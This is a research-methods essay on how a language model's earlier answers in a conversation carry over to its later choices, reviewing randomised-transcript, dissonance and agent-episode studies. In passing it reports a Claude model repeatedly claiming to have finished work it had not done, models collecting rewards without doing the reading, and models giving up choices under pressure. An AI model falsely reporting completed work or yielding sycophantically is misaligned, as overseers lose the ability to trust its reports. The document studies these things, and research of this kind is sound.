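Researchers could test whether a scale reflects the model's own preferences or the prompt format by randomizing the wording, option order and labels in each call. They would fit one set of values shared by all formats, plus adjustments for each format. They would then check whether the shared values predict choices in formats left out of the fit, including tasks where the model acts without seeing a list of options. The preferences are probably the model's own if the shared values predict these choices and separate scales for each wording do no better. If the shared values fail in new formats, the researchers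 have measured only how the model responds to their prompts.

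## Language models that choose repeatedly within one conversation

A language model generates each token from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If a researcher asks twenty questions in one conversation, the prompt for the twentieth contains the first nineteen questions and answers. Separate calls keep this history, $H_t$, out of the prompt, but any test run as one conversation includes it, so carry-over is possible. Carry-over is also possible in agent episodes, where a model chooses each action using a log of its earlier ones.

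Carry-over of this kind leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. A researcher can therefore remove it by deleting the transcript, and the model will answer with its original probabilities. Someone who has had tea every day for a month can't be reset this way. An effect that persists in a fresh call must have another source, such as further training on earlier conversations or a memory feature that copies notes from one conversation into the next.

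### The model's random draws

In free-choice experiments, a person's first choice reflects tastes they already had, so later choices that reflect the same tastes can look like an effect of choosing. Repeated runs of one model largely avoid this problem. Suppose a researcher asks a model in 100 identically worded conversations whether it would rather write code or a poem, and it picks code in 60. The model had read the same text before each answer, so only random token sampling separated those 60 conversations from the other 40. If the model's answers to a second question then differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the text of the first answer must have caused the difference.

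*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related point about a guessing game. A model that has supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10 may later report that it was 7, but it may have settled on 7 only after the later question added new text. The paper uses "deferred commitment" to name the error of treating the report as evidence of an earlier hidden choice. For the same reason, a model's explanation of why it preferred code is weak evidence that it had that reason when it chose.

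With people, habit and fixed differences in taste can produce exactly the same sequences of choices, as Pólya's urn shows. Runs of one model from one prompt have no lasting differences between them, so if the model picks code 60% of the time at first, but 75% of the time after picking code and 40% after picking a poem, independent errors around fixed values can't explain the pattern. The argument fails if the researcher pools conversations with different wordings or option orders, since those differences last throughout each conversation. And if the model writes out its reasons before answering, those reasons, rather than the choice itself, may cause the later difference.

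### Randomising the transcript

A model that picks code 99% of the time will produce very few histories with a poem in them. The researcher can instead choose the first answer by coin toss and write it into the model's turn. The model's prior preferences then can't explain any difference in its later choices, just as when a first choice is randomly imposed on a person. The same model can also continue from both versions, whereas a person can experience only one.

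Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, applied this method to 22 models with public weights. The questions concerned 120 subjects, such as chess, and each had a yes-or-no answer. A typical pair asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong set the first answer to "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token, and measured the coupling

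$$\kappa = \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{first yes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{first yes})} - \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{first no})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{first no})}.$$

If a model answers yes to the second question 70% of the time after answering yes to the first, and 60% of the time after answering no, the coupling is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 in log-odds.

In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The changes went in both directions. In one version of Mistral 7B, a first yes made a second yes more likely in 48% of pairs and less likely in most of the rest. Comparing only the overall share of yes answers could miss most of the carry-over in such a model, because the changes would largely cancel out.

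The direction of the coupling can also depend on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. The coupling was positive in 12% of pairs when one small Qwen model was instructed to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it was instructed to answer as a helpful assistant. A carry-over correction estimated under one prompt could therefore increase the error under another.

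Some of the coupling may come from good imitation. The survey prompt told models to answer as a randomly selected adult, and an adult who calls chess a sport is probably more likely than others to call it physically demanding. A model that plays one such person consistently should connect the two answers, even if nothing like a preference has changed. Imitation doesn't easily explain the Qwen model's results, since a new role would hardly reverse the relationship between most pairs of questions. Armstrong also notes that inserted answers may affect a model differently from answers it generates itself. The models were asked for judgements about the world, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is for choices between things a model might want.

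Armstrong found that erasing a single pattern of internal activity removed at least 83% of the coupling in every model. The erasure also changed answers to questions asked on their own, which makes it a doubtful way to recover preferences free of carry-over. Even with a gentler version, two of the models kept only 60% and 66% of those answers.

Analyzing longer histories requires a model of how carry-over builds up. Suppose code is worth 0.4 more than a poem on the logit scale, each earlier choice of code adds 0.3 to that difference, and each earlier choice of a poem subtracts 0.3. The language model then picks code 79% of the time after the experimenter inserts three code choices into the history, and 38% of the time after three inserted poems. These shares correspond to value differences of 1.3 and −0.5, which average to the original 0.4. If the model had chosen freely, most histories would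 have contained more code than poems, and an analyst who ignored carry-over would have estimated more than 0.4. Averaging the two differences assumes that code and poem choices have equal and opposite effects. Calls with no earlier choices can test this assumption, because the model should pick code in 60% of them.

In an adaptive test, an earlier answer changes both the later menus and the text the model reads. To separate these effects, a researcher can replay a recorded conversation with one early answer changed and all the later menus kept the same. If the replay also keeps the recorded answers between the changed answer and the choice being measured, it measures only the direct effect of the change, not any effect through those answers.

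### Hiding or contradicting an earlier answer

Researchers can also hide a model's earlier answer from it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, usually adding advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first one, and 32.5% of the time when "xx" had replaced it. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Every question appeared in both conditions, so Gemma knowing some cities better than others can't explain the difference.

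In a separate test, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and inserted the wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. A model can check an inserted answer to a question like this against the facts. It can't do that for a choice between two poems, so an inserted preference might have more influence than an inserted error.

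In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to pick the better of two chatbot replies, then calmly thanked them for preferring the other one. This resembled the card-trick experiment with photographs of faces, but the original choice stayed in the transcript. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4–33%. Models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak.

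Wu then repeated the test with the model's choice in the transcript but not its reasons. In DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But the rise was significant in only four of the fifteen models, and six almost always detected the contradiction in both versions. Most models, then, don't seem to rely on the recorded reasons to detect it.

The result suggests that researchers who swap a model's choice in a randomised transcript should also replace its stated reasons, because some models will detect a conflict between the new choice and the old reasons. But the new reasons might by themselves change the model's later choices. Inserting answers without reasons avoids this, but produces histories unlike those of a model that normally explains its choices.

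### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

The best-known test of carry-over in a language model used a design from research on cognitive dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. In the same conversation, the model then rated Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia on four seven-point scales. The instructions described the ratings as an unrelated task and asked for the model's "true perceptions", not ones based on the essay.

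The ratings followed the essay anyway. In the first study, with 50 conversations per group, ratings were about two standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the control essay, and almost as far below the control ratings after a hostile one. Telling a model to ignore its history does not reliably remove carry-over.

The second study used 900 conversations and varied whether GPT-4o seemed to have a choice. In some conversations, the researchers ordered it to write one kind of essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The table shows the average rating in standard deviations from the overall mean.

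| Essay | Ordered | Apparently chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile groups was about a third larger when GPT-4o seemed to choose (2.32) than when it followed an order (1.76). People also tend to change their attitudes more after writing an essay if they believe they chose to write it. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of human selfhood, but leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one. They accept that earlier text can influence later text without such an analogue, but argue that this influence shouldn't depend on whether the model seemed to choose.

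Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model does depends on the text it is given, and that small changes in a prompt often have large effects. They repeated the first study and added conversations in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, so the shift could occur without the model writing or choosing the essay.

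This is a good argument against reading the first study as evidence of dissonance, but Cummins et al. did not repeat the choice manipulation. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr and colleagues answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

The effect of choice may also have a simpler explanation. An essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than one they were told to write. So a model that continues the text as if it were a consistent speaker should give more weight to the chosen essay, whether or not the model has anything like a self.

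Lehr and colleagues checked whether the chosen essays were better or more strongly worded. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored the essays, and adjusting for its scores barely changed the result. Editing the transcripts would be a stronger check. The researchers could place every essay after both versions of the request, so that only the request differed. They could also add a version in which a different writer had freely chosen the essay. If this version moved the ratings just as much, the result would give little support to an analogue of selfhood.

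GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on a current model. Wu's and Armstrong's studies include some newer models, but neither tests whether apparent choice strengthens carry-over.

### Agents that move between topics

Other experiments let models decide what to do over a longer episode. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) gave three Claude models from 2025 a virtual environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room held letters on topics that the model had named as interesting in earlier, separate calls. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model explored the rooms in ten sessions with no prices, ten in which entering a room cost coins, and ten in which entering earned them. The room with the model's favourite topics cost ten times as much as the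 room with criticism when entry cost coins, and paid a tenth as much when entry earned them.

In Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, the model read a log of up to 100 earlier actions before each action, so later choices could easily depend on earlier ones. They randomised which room held which theme, shuffled the letters, and began each session with a tour so that the model knew its options. These controls prevent a preference for room 1 from looking like a preference for philosophy, but they don't remove carry-over from earlier choices.

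With no prices, Claude Opus 4 took 42% of its letters from the favourite room, and Claude Sonnet 4 took 55%. The shares fell to 36% and 28% when entry cost coins, and to 33% and 25% when entry earned coins. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took only 26% from the favourite room even without prices, about the share expected by chance. When entry paid, it mostly chose the room with criticism and spent much of the session going in and out to collect coins.

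Tagliabue and Dung argue that choosing the favourite room a quarter of the time, at ten times the price, still suggests a strong preference. But the price was less of a deterrent than it sounds. The models had 200 coins, enough to enter the favourite room ten times, and one entry let them read every letter in it. Nobody had told them what the coins were for. The researchers acknowledge that models could also collect rewards without reading anything, so some of the visits show a preference for coins rather than criticism.

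Carry-over from earlier choices makes the letter counts harder to interpret. Sonnet 4 often stopped reading and wrote one similar diary entry after another, and Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Once a log contains ten visits to a room, the model may make an eleventh because of the first ten. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to the ten sessions in each condition than to the number of letters.

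The first room choice in each session is cleaner evidence, since no earlier room choice could have influenced it. The coin rules began only after the fourth letter, so first choices should be comparable across all 30 sessions per model. Opus 4 chose its favourite room first in 23 sessions and Sonnet 4 in 26, compared with the 7 or 8 expected by chance. This is good evidence that these two models' stated interests predict what they do, at least right after a tour of the options.

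The researchers could measure the effect of prices by copying each session after the fourth letter and continuing it three times, once under each set of rules, so that all three versions share the same history. They could also draw the first room at random in some sessions to see whether models return to a room because they have already been there.

*Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. Ratings of the tasks' helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the models' choices. Mythos Preview's choices were more closely related to difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that involve more autonomy. The LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that the assessment of Mythos 5, a newer model,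 followed similar procedures.

A test like this avoids carry-over only if every pair has its own call. If many pairs share a conversation, a model that happens to pick two hard tasks early on might keep picking hard ones, and the choices would show the same relationship with difficulty. Asking some of the pairs both in separate calls and in a shared conversation would show whether this matters.

*Section 5* of the same summary describes Mythos Preview as more robust to nudging than earlier models. That is reassuring about pressure from users, but it is weak evidence that the model resists influence from its own answers, because robustness to one influence may not extend to another. In Wu's experiment, most models rejected a calm false claim about their choice, but under explicit pressure the typical model gave up its choice about 91% of the time.

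### Is a fresh call the right baseline?

Deployed models often make choices hours into a task, after reading thousands of words of earlier work. Testing each choice in a new conversation might therefore measure preferences that the model rarely acts on in deployment. According to the LessWrong post, people encountered very different versions of Claude Opus 4.8, partly because of context. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview includes manual "high-context" interviews as well as task choices.

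Using a separate call for each question removes carry-over between questions, but the answers can still depend on how the prompt is worded. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire about their own wellbeing, with a separate call for each item. Total scores could range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 with the standard prompt and 204 when it also had to put its reply in a code block, while repeated runs with the same prompt typically varied by only about 5 points. These results don't establish which of the two scores, if either, described the model.

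A researcher who wants to predict behaviour in deployment needs an average over the histories that occur there:

$$P_{\text{deployed}}(\text{code}) = \sum_h w(h)\,P(\text{code}\mid h),$$

where $w(h)$ is how often history $h$ occurs. Suppose a model picks code over a poem 60% of the time in fresh calls, 85% after a long programming session and 40% after a session of creative writing. If nine in ten deployed conversations are about programming, it will pick code 80.5% of the time. The fresh call underestimates this considerably.

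But 80.5% is not a better measure of a stable preference. It depends on what users ask for, and would fall to 62.5% if half of the conversations were about creative writing. Some of the histories also contain the model's own earlier choices, so a few random picks of code could raise the average. This carry-over is a real effect and belongs in an estimate used to predict what the model will do, but a researcher who wants to find out what the model values across situations needs to remove it.

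Perhaps models could correct for context themselves. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let two models ask a fresh copy of themselves a question without details such as a person's race and gender. Both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer. This is useful when everyone agrees that the omitted details should be irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the copy's answer is the model's real preference. That answer is also text in the transcript, and Gemma often gave up its own answers when shown advice attributed to a nonexistent model. Researchers could replace the copy's answer with a random one to test whether the models would adopt that too.

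A more informative baseline would use many histories. The researcher would collect real long conversations, insert randomly chosen earlier answers into some of them, end each with the same menu, and include fresh calls for comparison. If the model picks code 55–65% of the time in every case, fresh calls summarize its choices well and the preference is probably stable. If the share ranges from 20% to 95%, no single number describes the preference, and the researcher should report how the share varies with the history.
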